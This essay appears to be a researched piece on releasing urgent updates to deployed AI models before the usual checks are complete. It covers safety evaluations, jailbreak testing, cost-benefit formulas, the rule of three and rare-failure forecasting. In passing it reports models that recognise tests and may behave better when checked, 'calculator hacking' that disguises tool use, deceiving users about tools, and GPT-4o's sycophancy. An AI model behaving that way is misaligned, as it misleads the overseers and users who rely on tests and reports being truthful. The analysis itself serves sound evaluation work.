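# Emergency updates to deployed models and the tests skipped under time pressure

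## How a deployed model is updated and what is normally checked first

A deployed model is one that people or other systems already rely on, such as the model behind ChatGPT or one a bank uses to estimate how many of its borrowers will fail to repay. Owners keep changing these models to correct faults, keep them current or improve them, and they ordinarily run a series of checks before releasing each change. An emergency update is a change that the owner releases before those checks are complete, because waiting seems worse than going ahead.

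Deployed models change often, even without emergencies. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to it in about a year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of documents describing its models, has sixteen entries for the Gemini family dated between February and early November 2026. The cards for three successive versions of Gemini Flash are dated July 21, August 13 and September 2.

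### Five ways to change a model

A chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the ordinary software around them. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful text. A developer can change either the software or the weights, and how quickly they can release the change and how easily they can reverse it depend mostly on which one they change.

The lightest change is to the system prompt, text that the developer places before every conversation to set the model's role and tone and tell it what to avoid. Editing it takes minutes, the new text can reach every user the same day, and the developer can undo the change by restoring the old wording. In April 2025, when an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI first responded with a new system prompt late on a Sunday night, which the programmer Simon Willison describes as a temporary fix in *Expanding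 on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations. Editing the prompt does not change the weights, so any bad tendency that an instruction suppresses remains in the model.

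A filter is a separate program, often a small model called a classifier, that reads what the user sends or what the main model writes and blocks some of it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so they show how much filters alone can change. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos, with looser filters, to people and organisations it has vetted. Changing the threshold of an existing filter is quick, but building a new one takes longer, presumably days or weeks, because the developer has to measure both what the filter misses and how much harmless use it blocks. Either change is easy to reverse by restoring the old filter.

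Configuration settings control which model answers, how long it may reason, which tools it can use, and which accounts get stricter treatment. Some of these settings exist only because the model was trained to support them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model so that its refusal boundary, the line between requests it fulfils and requests it declines, can shift for users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. After that training, OpenAI can change the setting for a particular account in moments and reverse it just as quickly.

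Further training changes the model's weights. OpenAI says it starts from a base model that has already learned from a large body of text, and trains it on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. Teams test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one candidate. Five such updates in a year is about one every ten weeks, though this is only a loose guide to how long each one takes.

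The practical way to undo further training is a rollback, which replaces the new version of the model with the previous one, because developers cannot remove a single unwanted behavior from the weights afterwards. A rollback also discards any improvements the update made. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o in April 2025 because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

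The largest change is a new model, with a new base and all the later training redone, which takes months. The developer can keep the old model running alongside the new one and switch back if necessary, but customers who have rebuilt their own software around the new model then have to rebuild it again. Version numbers don't reliably show whether a release has a new base or only more training. Google DeepMind warns in *Gemini 3.7 Flash* that the model's knowledge runs to March 2026 in some domains but may stop at January 2025 in others, in line with the older Gemini 3 family. That looks like newer material added to an older base.

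### What OpenAI checked before a release in 2025

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI described its routine checks one by one and said which of them could stop a launch.

It began with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions and tasks that the company runs on a candidate model without involving users. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Such tests are also well suited to catching regressions, meaning things that the old version did correctly and the new one does not, but they find a regression only if they include a question about the affected behavior.

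In-house experts then spent a good deal of time using the candidate, a step OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". These experts were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, and OpenAI relied on their judgment and taste to notice what automated tests and user statistics might miss.

Safety evaluations measured the model against a fixed bar, and a failure blocked the release. They mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested the model's answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It had some tests for deception and for hallucination (confidently making up facts), but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

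OpenAI did some safety testing only for certain releases. If a model might be among the most capable in existence, OpenAI tested whether it could contribute to severe harm through cyberattacks or biological weapons. It used red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its weaknesses, for those models and for products that brought new kinds of risk. A routine adjustment to a chatbot's personality would presumably have had neither kind of testing.

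The last step was a small A/B test, in which a few users received the new version while the rest kept the old one. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. The candidate had already gone through the safety checks, which matters because an A/B test exposes real people to the model.

In spring 2025, a model that invented facts, misled people or had an unpleasant character could in principle pass all of OpenAI's release-blocking tests. Staff then used their judgment to decide whether to release it. After the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which OpenAI had launched despite the unease of some expert testers, the company promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

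After deciding to release an update, many developers use a staged rollout, giving the new version to a small share of users and then to larger shares if nothing goes wrong. This resembles an A/B test, but its purpose is to limit the damage from a release already decided on, rather than to help make that decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. Stages that short will catch a crash or a flood of complaints but miss faults that show up only over weeks of use.

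### What developers tested in 2026

By 2026 the list of checks had grown much longer, at least for the largest models. Developers publish the checks and their results in system cards, which accompany a release. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers catastrophic risks, cyberattack skills, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), the model's welfare, and capabilities.

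Part of this work is slow because it needs people. Experts in virology and in chemical and biological defence tried to develop attack scenarios with the model's help and rated how much it contributed. In another exercise, five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Anthropic may omit some high-effort studies when a model does not advance the frontier of AI capability, because it considers the results unlikely to change its risk assessment. A shorter set of tests is therefore already routine for such models.

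Some tests use a different version of the model from the one customers receive. Anthropic tests several snapshots taken during training and bases its final risk judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. For much of the biological red teaming, it used an earlier snapshot without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because a model that refuses to answer would look less knowledgeable than it is. Anthropic considers that snapshot representative, which is probably right for dangerous knowledge, since a little more training is unlikely to remove it. But the snapshot would be weak evidence about tone or honesty, which late training can change.

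Before GPT-6 Astra, the first point at which a test result could block an OpenAI model was its public release. Astra was the company's first model to reach the level of cyber capability it labels Critical, and OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that the model had to pass before staff could use it. Staff use was then restricted for a period before the model became more widely available inside the company.

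Most of the safety scores in the Astra card describe the model without its filters, because OpenAI wants the underlying behaviour to meet the bar without them. These scores remain informative if OpenAI later changes a filter, but they don't measure how the whole product performs. OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help, with a fixed set of attacks. Half of them came from an attacking program not used in Astra's training. A harder test used attackers that adapt to the model's replies, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt in a series. OpenAI also replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which directly checks for regressions. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a separate set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

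Google's list is similar. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, with outside testing in several areas and monitoring after launch. Google publishes less documentation for smaller updates. For example, the Gemini 3.7 Flash model card refers readers to the previous version's card for how Google evaluated the model.

Developers sometimes release a model even when tests have found problems. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 after its automated audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, though less than in Mythos 5, its direct predecessor. When OpenAI saw regressions in jailbreak resistance in two models it released in November 2026, it adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, considers this a partial remedy.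 Test results can also be wrong. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had configured the evaluations incorrectly.

### The equivalent at a bank

In banking, validation means that people able to challenge a model's developers test whether the model works as intended and where it fails. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the current American statement of good practice, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on April 17, 2026. It is not binding, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models, such as one that estimates losses from borrowers' histories. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, so the comparison with chatbots is only an analogy.

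In validation, reviewers first check conceptual soundness, which means whether the model's design, assumptions and choice of data make sense for its purpose. A model of mortgage defaults built only on years of rising house prices could fit its data closely and still fail this review. Outcomes analysis then compares the model's predictions with what happened, for instance by back-testing, which runs the model on past periods whose results the bank already knows. After release, ongoing monitoring looks for signs that customers, products or markets have moved away from the conditions the model was made for. If they have, the bank may recalibrate the model, rebuild it, or apply an overlay, which is a manual adjustment to the output that leaves the model unchanged.

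AI developers have no close equivalent to banks' outcomes analysis. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but most chatbot answers have no later event to check them against. Thumbs-up ratings are a weak substitute because people can like bad advice. Conceptual soundness is also harder to assess. Reviewers can examine a language model's training data and reward signals, but nobody can yet read its weights the way an analyst reads the terms of a loss model. Bank regulators allow for a similar problem. Where a model's theory is hard to assess, a bank may compare the model with others or use methods that help interpret its output.

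The most transferable idea is "effective challenge", the bank regulators' term for critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. The experts need the competence to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence in the organisation to get changes made. OpenAI's hands-on testers in 2025 clearly had the competence, but their doubts carried too little weight to hold back a launch. Anthropic ran most of its 2026 evaluations in-house and used findings from outside testers in its launch decision, which added independence without giving those testers a veto. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators judge a validation by how rigorous and effective the review is, and they don't prescribe an organisational structure. They generally expect validation before a model's first use but allow for urgent business need. They also let its depth vary with how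 much the bank depends on the model and how often and how much the model changes.

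## What makes an update an emergency

An update is an emergency when waiting for the usual checks would allow more harm than those checks could be expected to prevent. This depends on how many people the fault is still harming as well as how severe it is. A moderate fault that hurts thousands of people a day may need a fix before a full set of tests is finished. Even a serious fault can wait for those tests if the developer has already switched off the affected feature.

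Whether an update is an emergency also depends on the check. A fix that can't wait three weeks for a study with outside experts could easily wait an hour for an automated test, so it is more accurate to call an update too urgent for a particular check than to call it an emergency outright.

### Deadlines, routine updates and commercial wishes

Software engineers call an urgent repair a hot fix. In *Hot Fixing Software*, a review of 91 papers on the practice, Hanna, Clark and colleagues (2024) define a hot fix as an unplanned improvement to a live system that addresses a specific, time-critical issue. They let each business decide what "time-critical" means, and accept that the issue may matter to only one important customer. This broad definition is reasonable for a survey of the field, but a company could use it to call almost any change it wants for commercial reasons an emergency.

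Researchers who collect hot fixes can measure how quickly a bug was fixed, but speed is an imperfect sign of urgency. A bug fixed the same day may only have been easy, and an urgent one can take weeks. *HotBugs.jar* (2025), a benchmark of hot fixes, selected bugs that developers had marked as high priority and that were reported and resolved on the day of a release.

Organisations that run computing services tend to be stricter. Micro Focus' *Emergency Change (process ST 2.4)* reserves the emergency route for repairing errors that are already doing severe damage to the business. Business improvements go through the normal process, with high priority at most, even if someone wants them immediately. Isambard's *Emergency Changes*, the rules of a supercomputing service, also allow an emergency change to prevent a critical incident, but exclude work that is "urgent but not critical". Joe the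 IT Guy's *Emergency Change Management Drama* quotes ITIL 4, a widely used framework for managing IT services, which recommends that emergency changes still get the same testing as normal changes as far as possible.

A deadline alone does not make an update an emergency. If a company misses a launch announced for Tuesday, the existing model does no more harm on Wednesday than it did on Monday. The company also knew the date in advance and could have started testing earlier. Some deadlines, such as the security deadlines described below, reflect harm that waiting would cause, but then the harm, rather than the date, makes the update an emergency.

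Most updates are routine and can wait for the next scheduled release. In one study of Microsoft that Hanna and colleagues review, hot fixes dealt with only 3.8% of the important issues customers reported.

### A calculation for a single test

Suppose a developer has a fix ready and must either release it now or test it first. Five quantities matter:

- h is the harm per day from the present model.
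- T is the number of days the test takes.
- p is the chance that the fix has a serious fault.
- q is the chance that the test finds such a fault.
- L is the extra loss if the developer releases the fault.

Waiting for the test costs hT. The test catches a serious fault with probability pq, and each catch saves L, so on average the test saves pqL. Skipping it pays only if

hT > pqL

In a hypothetical case, h is 10 units of harm a day, T is two days, p is 0.1, q is 0.6 and L is 1,000 units. Waiting causes 20 units of harm and the test prevents 60 on average, so the developer should test. The total expected loss is 100 units with immediate release and 60 with testing first, of which 20 come from the delay and 40 from faults that the test misses.

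With the other numbers unchanged, skipping the test would be better if the present harm were above 30 a day, if the test took more than six days, or if it caught fewer than one serious fault in five. The delay from a one-hour automated test would add only about 0.4 in harm, so the test would be worth running even if it caught just one serious fault in a hundred, which would prevent 1 in harm.

The calculation assumes that the fix ends the present harm completely, that the harm is the same every day, and that the developer can repair any fault the test finds without further delay. The last assumption matters little. If each repair took another five days, the expected harm from testing first would rise by only 3, because the developer would need the repair just 6% of the time.

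### Who bears the cost of delay

Urgency usually comes from a regime change, an incident or competition, and the cost of delay falls on different people in each.

A regime change is a shift in the world that makes the data used to build a model less representative of current conditions, as the pandemic did for many banks' models. Delay in updating the model first harms whoever relies on its output. A bank may set aside too little money for bad loans, or refuse credit to people who would have repaid it.

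In an incident, the model is harming its users or third parties. The flattering version of GPT-4o gave bad advice to the people who used it. If a chatbot helps criminals break into a hospital's network, the victims may never have used the chatbot.

When a rival launches something better, the developer suffers most of the harm because it loses customers. Its users still have the product they had the day before. They miss an improvement, which can matter a great deal if it concerns, say, medical advice, but that is true whenever a useful update is delayed. Users who urgently need the better product can often switch to the rival's, so the launch can reduce the harm that delay does to them while increasing the developer's losses.

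This matters because the developer makes the decision. If the 10 units a day in the example are the developer's lost sales, and it would bear only 200 of the 1,000 units of loss from a faulty release, then waiting for the test would lose it 20 units and save it an expected 12, so it skips the test. Counting everybody's losses, waiting still loses 20 units but saves an expected 60. A developer can honestly conclude that an update is too urgent to wait when waiting is clearly better for everyone taken together.

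The opposite mistake is also common. The American standards agency NIST observes in its *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* that organisations tend to see disruption from a patch as harm they do to themselves, and disruption from a cyberattack as harm that others do to them. This makes inaction feel safer than it is. NIST considers the view misleading because an organisation can largely control disruption from a patch, but not from an attack.

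### Lowering the harm or the possible loss

A developer can often lower h by containing the problem, for example by switching off the faulty feature. If containment cuts the harm in the example from 10 a day to 2, the harm during the two-day test falls from 20 to 4. The new h has to include whatever users lose while the feature is off.

A staged rollout lowers L because a fault that shows up early reaches only some users. If it cuts L from 1,000 to 300, the test saves only 18, slightly less than the 20 lost by running it.

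| Situation | Cost of waiting (hT) | Loss the test prevents (pqL) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 20 | 60 | Test first |
| Containment, h = 2 | 4 | 60 | Test first |
| Staged rollout, L = 300 | 20 | 18 | Release, narrowly |
| Both | 4 | 18 | Test first |

The third row makes the staged rollout look better than it is, because users who haven't yet received the fix still suffer the old harm. If the developer gives the fix to 10% of users and watches for two days, the other 90% wait as long as they would have waited for the test. Staging saves them time only if the early stages are shorter than the test.

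Containing a problem makes an update less urgent, so it is usually the better first step. In the United States, for example, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets deadlines for federal agencies to deal with known flaws, and taking a system off the internet can change the deadline, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

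### When to install a security patch

Security patches are the best-studied case of this trade-off. Installing a patch at once may break a working system, but waiting leaves a known vulnerability unfixed. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) tried to calculate the best time to install a patch.

In their model, the chance that a patch will turn out to be faulty falls over time, because other people install it and report problems. The chance of a break-in rises, at least at first, as attackers learn of the flaw and share tools for exploiting it. The administrator should install the patch at the earliest time when

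(chance the patch fails × cost of recovering from it) + cost of installing it ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of recovering from that

Beattie and colleagues measure all of these burdens in a common unit, administrators' time. In a later model, Ioannidis, Pym and Williams treat the choice as a trade-off between confidentiality (keeping data secret) and availability (keeping systems running). A chatbot's owner would find a common unit harder to agree on, since it might have to weigh an hour without service against a few pieces of dangerous advice.

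To estimate how often patches fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. No patch existed for 24 of them. Vendors revised or withdrew 20 of the other 112 patches (18%). Of those 20, three needed a second revision and one was withdrawn and never reissued. Shostack, a co-author, later said that about one patch in six failed and that most replacements came within roughly 30 days.

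Vendors took a median of 17.5 days to announce that a patch was faulty, but the average was 64 days and the longest was 500. Announcements became noticeably rarer after about 10 days and again after about 30, and Beattie and colleagues recommend installing a patch at either point.

These recommendations have a weaker basis than the model. Beattie and colleagues had no usable data on how the chance of a break-in rises over time, so the 10 and 30 days come only from the record of faulty patches, which contains 20 cases. They acknowledge that the two bends in the curve could be accidents of a small sample. They also counted any revision as a fault. One Microsoft patch was recorded as faulty for six months, although it did no harm for the first four. The 18% therefore probably overestimates the rate of serious faults, though they may also have missed some revisions.

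In this study, waiting is a slow test that other people carry out. About half of the faulty patches came to light within 17.5 days, so T is 17.5 and q is 0.5. With h at 10 and L at 1,000, as in the earlier example, that wait would add 175 in losses and prevent about 90. A two-day test that catches 60% of faults is a much better choice than waiting two and a half weeks.

Beattie and colleagues also note that their advice would work less well if everyone followed it, because nobody would be left to find the faults. A chatbot's developer already has this problem, because no one else runs its new version first unless the developer uses a staged rollout, which makes some of its own users the early adopters.

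### How quickly attackers now act

A wait of 10 or 30 days is hard to defend today for flaws that attackers want to use. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports data from the security company Rapid7 showing that in the third quarter of 2026, attackers began exploiting high-severity flaws an average of three days after disclosure. Of the 43 such flaws Rapid7 tracked, 34 needed neither a login nor any action by a user. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates from the security company Mandiant's investigations that exploitation began an average of seven days before a patch existed.

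Both figures cover flaws that attackers exploited, but most flaws are never known to be exploited. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. That is much longer than Rapid7's three days, presumably because Garrity's count includes older and less severe flaws. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly the same as in the two previous years, even though the number of published flaws had risen sharply. The share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

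So the safe wait before patching has become very short for a small minority of flaws, and a single waiting time for all patches no longer makes sense. CISA's directive of June 2026 accordingly sets different deadlines for different flaws. Satter (2026) reports in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that federal agencies must fix, disable or disconnect systems with the most serious flaws within three calendar days. Other deadlines run to 60 days, and some low-risk flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. CISA (2026) expects that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

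Many organisations patch far more slowly than this. Moody's found that the median time to patch flaws already known to be under attack was 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). These organisations probably don't spend most of that time on careful testing.

### Three hard cases

Sometimes a developer discovers a harm that has been going on for a long time. Suppose a model has been giving slightly bad financial advice for 300 days, causing 1 unit of harm a day. No fix can undo those 300 units, though the total may alarm the developer into wanting to release one that evening. Two more days of testing would allow 2 more units of harm but prevent 60 on average, so this is not an emergency, even if it is embarrassing. It can become an emergency if the discovery itself increases the harm. NIST points out that a security flaw usually becomes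 more dangerous once it is public, because attackers then start working on ways to use it. Publishing a method for getting forbidden help from a chatbot probably has the same effect.

The reverse case is a fault that has harmed nobody yet but could be catastrophic. Here h is the daily chance of the disaster multiplied by its size. A 1-in-10,000 daily chance of losing a million units gives an h of 100, so a two-day test adds an expected loss of 200 and the update is an emergency. Isambard's rule would cover it, because the rule includes preventing an incident, while Micro Focus's rule, read literally, would not. But nobody can estimate such small chances well. If the true figure is 1 in 100,000, h is only 10 and the developer should test. A hurried repair to a safety mechanism might also fail catastrophically, which would raise L. Containment is particularly valuable here because it reduces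 the danger without requiring an accurate estimate.

The third case is an emergency that the developer caused by rushing the previous release. It still counts as an emergency because users suffer the same harm each day whatever caused it, and refusing them a quick fix to discipline the developer would be perverse. But the history affects p, because a team that has just released a serious fault, and is now tired and under pressure, is more likely than usual to release another. The previous version may also still be available, and going back to it is usually safer than writing something new because people have already used it for months.

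Emergencies of this kind seem to be common. One study of Google Play covered by Hanna and colleagues looked at app updates released very soon after the previous one and traced them to simple development mistakes. Another found that video games with frequent updates tended to have a higher proportion of urgent ones. But at Facebook and the currency-trading company OANDA, more frequent deployment did not lead to more hot fixes. If a developer keeps having emergencies, its ordinary release process probably needs attention, and a faster emergency procedure would only hide the problem.

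### When nobody knows p or L

One objection is that a developer in a real emergency doesn't know how likely the fix is to be faulty or how much damage a fault would do. Beattie and colleagues concede much of this about their own model. They could not supply values for the chance and cost of a break-in because these vary so much between sites. They add that recovering from a bad patch might cost more than recovering from an attack, for example if the patch corrupted files for a year before anyone noticed.

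The developer only needs to judge which side is larger, without knowing the exact values. In the worked example, the loss from waiting is 20 and the test catches 60% of serious faults, so testing is worthwhile if p times L is above about 33. Someone who thinks a faulty release would cause a loss of at least 1,000 then has to judge only whether the chance of a fault is above 3.3%. Many people could answer that with some confidence even if they couldn't say whether the chance was 5% or 20%.

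Past releases can help estimate p. Past security patches give a rough starting point of one in six for faults of any size, though Hanna and colleagues cite work suggesting that many security patches are safe enough to apply without testing. No comparable record for AI models is large enough to use. The five major updates to GPT-4o, for example, are too few to establish a rate.

Organisations can also make most of the decision beforehand. NIST considers a separate risk assessment for every new flaw infeasible and advises planning responses in advance. CISA's deadlines depend on four questions that an agency can answer quickly: whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control. These questions mostly concern h, which is often easier to observe, and none requires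 an estimate of p or L. CISA settled the rest of the trade-off when it set the deadlines. This approach loses some accuracy, since the same deadline applies to a well-made patch and a bad one.

The objection is strongest against q. A developer may believe its tests catch 60% of serious faults when they catch almost none of the kind the new fix has introduced. Overestimating q makes a poor test look worth waiting for and makes a fix that passes it look safer than it is. The people most likely to have an opinion on all these numbers at short notice are those who wrote the fix and want to release it, which is a good reason for somebody else to supply the estimates.

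## What is lost when a check is skipped, shortened or postponed

The chance that a test catches a serious fault, q in the calculation above, depends on how much of the test the developer runs, when, and on which version of the model. People use "skipping" a check to describe five decisions that leave different things unknown: the developer may omit the check, run less of it, run it after release, run it on an earlier version, or run it in full and overrule the result.

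### Five decisions that people call skipping

A developer that skips a check has to rely on what it already knew, which usually means assuming that the update changed nothing the check would have measured. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared that assumption with a forecast for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour such as deceiving the user about a tool. The researchers made the forecast by giving the new model conversations from earlier users and counting its bad replies. Overall, the forecast did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. But 11 of the 20 kinds became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5, and for eight of those the forecast was more accurate than the assumption. Assuming no change therefore works worst for the faults that a release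 check is meant to find.

Running less of a check gives weaker evidence about the right model. How much weaker depends on how rare the fault is.

Running the check after release eventually produces the same evidence, but users are exposed to any fault in the meantime. Developers are probably also less likely to act on the result, because doing so means withdrawing something people already use.

Testing an earlier version of a model gives good evidence about that version, which differs slightly from the updated one, but doesn't show what the last round of training changed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this as a threat to such trials, since a model's capabilities and behaviour can shift from one version to the next.

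Overruling a result is different from skipping a check, because the developer has the evidence and releases anyway, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o's expert testers had doubts. More time for testing would not have helped if nobody was going to act on the results. The developer may still not know how serious the fault is, since a tester's vague unease needs following up and a release tends to end that work.

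### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer runs n independent test conversations and sees no failures. If the model really fails at a rate r, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − r)^n

The developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any r that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives an upper bound of about

3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder to surgeons who report operations without a single death, traces the argument to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

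After 1,000 conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 300,000 failures a day.

The same reasoning gives the size of test a developer needs. Ruling out a rate r takes exactly log(0.05)/log(1 − r) clean trials, a formula that *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses as a stopping rule. For a fault in 1 of 100,000 conversations, that is about 300,000 trials. This is a lot of testing, but the fault would occur 1,000 times a day in the same service.

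The table gives the chance that a test of a given size shows at least one failure.

| True failure rate | 1,000 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials | 300,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |

Whether a developer should shorten a test depends on how rare the feared fault is. In the earlier example, with h at 10, p at 0.1 and L at 1,000, suppose 300,000 trials take three days. Stopping after the first day avoids 20 units of harm. If the fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, stopping early adds almost no expected loss. If it occurs once in 100,000, q falls from 95% to 63%, which adds an expected loss of 32 units, so the developer should finish the test.

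The same arithmetic applies when a developer repeats only part of a test on a new version. If an earlier version had no failures in 300,000 conversations and the developer repeats only 3,000 of them with the version it will release, that version could still fail as often as once in 1,000 conversations, a hundred times the limit established for the earlier version.

The bound also assumes that the developer recognises every failure. At this scale the grader is usually another model, and if it detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

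Developers should not use the upper bound as their best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when used in a later decision, and recommends using everything already known. If the old version failed once in 100,000 conversations and the update was small, the best guess after 1,000 clean tests is still near 1 in 100,000. A developer that used the upper bound of 0.3% in its calculation might keep a harmful old version in service because the replacement looked 300 times worse than it probably is.

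### Why test prompts are a poor sample of real use

The rule of three holds only if the trials are a random sample of the conversations the model will have after release, and test prompts rarely are. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the usual mix as synthetic prompts, prompts written by hand, and real prompts that the developer chose because they were difficult or adversarial.

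Choosing difficult prompts makes known faults look more common than they are in ordinary use, so these prompts are useful for stress-testing but poor for forecasting. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 cases, about what chance would give. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted it correctly in 12.

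Gaps in the test set cause error in the opposite direction, and they matter more for safety. Suppose that 1% of real conversations are of a kind the test set doesn't contain, perhaps in a language it omits. In the worst case, the model fails on all of them and still passes every test. The upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean trials is then about 1.3% instead of 0.3%, and more testing with the same set can't bring it below 1%.

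Test prompts are often not independent either. If 1,000 trials consist of ten answers to each of 100 prompts, and the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, the developer has really run 100 trials and the bound is 3%.

Whether a model gives harmful help depends on both the wording of the request and chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Judged on one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe, each giving harmful help with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given harmful help at least once with 74% of them and Qwen with 64%. A shortened test could therefore miss a difference between an old version and a new one. The most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings also raised one model's chance of answering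 a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes from about one in a million to 19%.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests and 5.4% of those from real conversations. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being checked, the 3/n bound applies only to its behaviour in tests.

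Replaying real conversations, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, deals with much of this. The developer takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the candidate write a new one. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of these replays as tests. Over several releases, forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough for most decisions. The worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers can probably reduce.

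Replaying past conversations suits urgent releases because nobody has to write new prompts. It works less well when the emergency is a change in the world, because past conversations may then be a poor guide to future ones. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A replay of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million.

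### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Several research groups have tried to learn more from a small number of trials. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) record the probability that each prompt produces a bad answer, not just whether it did so once. They take the ten highest probabilities and rescale them so that they fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They then extend the line to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a bad answer.

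When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the misuse settings tested, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low 34% of the time. Before a release, underestimating is usually more dangerous than overestimating. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method for such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

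Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, so their method does not correct for gaps in the test set. They also checked it only for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. With a 1,000-prompt test, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would pass that limit within 15 minutes.

Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, they could estimate harm that occurs about once in 10,000 answers. Ordinary testing would need 10 to 20 times as many samples. The method needs access to the weights, which a developer has. They have tried it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering, so it is unproven for the agents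 that developers now release.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than the unsafe version. They pause partway through the answers and spend more of the remaining effort on those that seem to be heading towards a failure.

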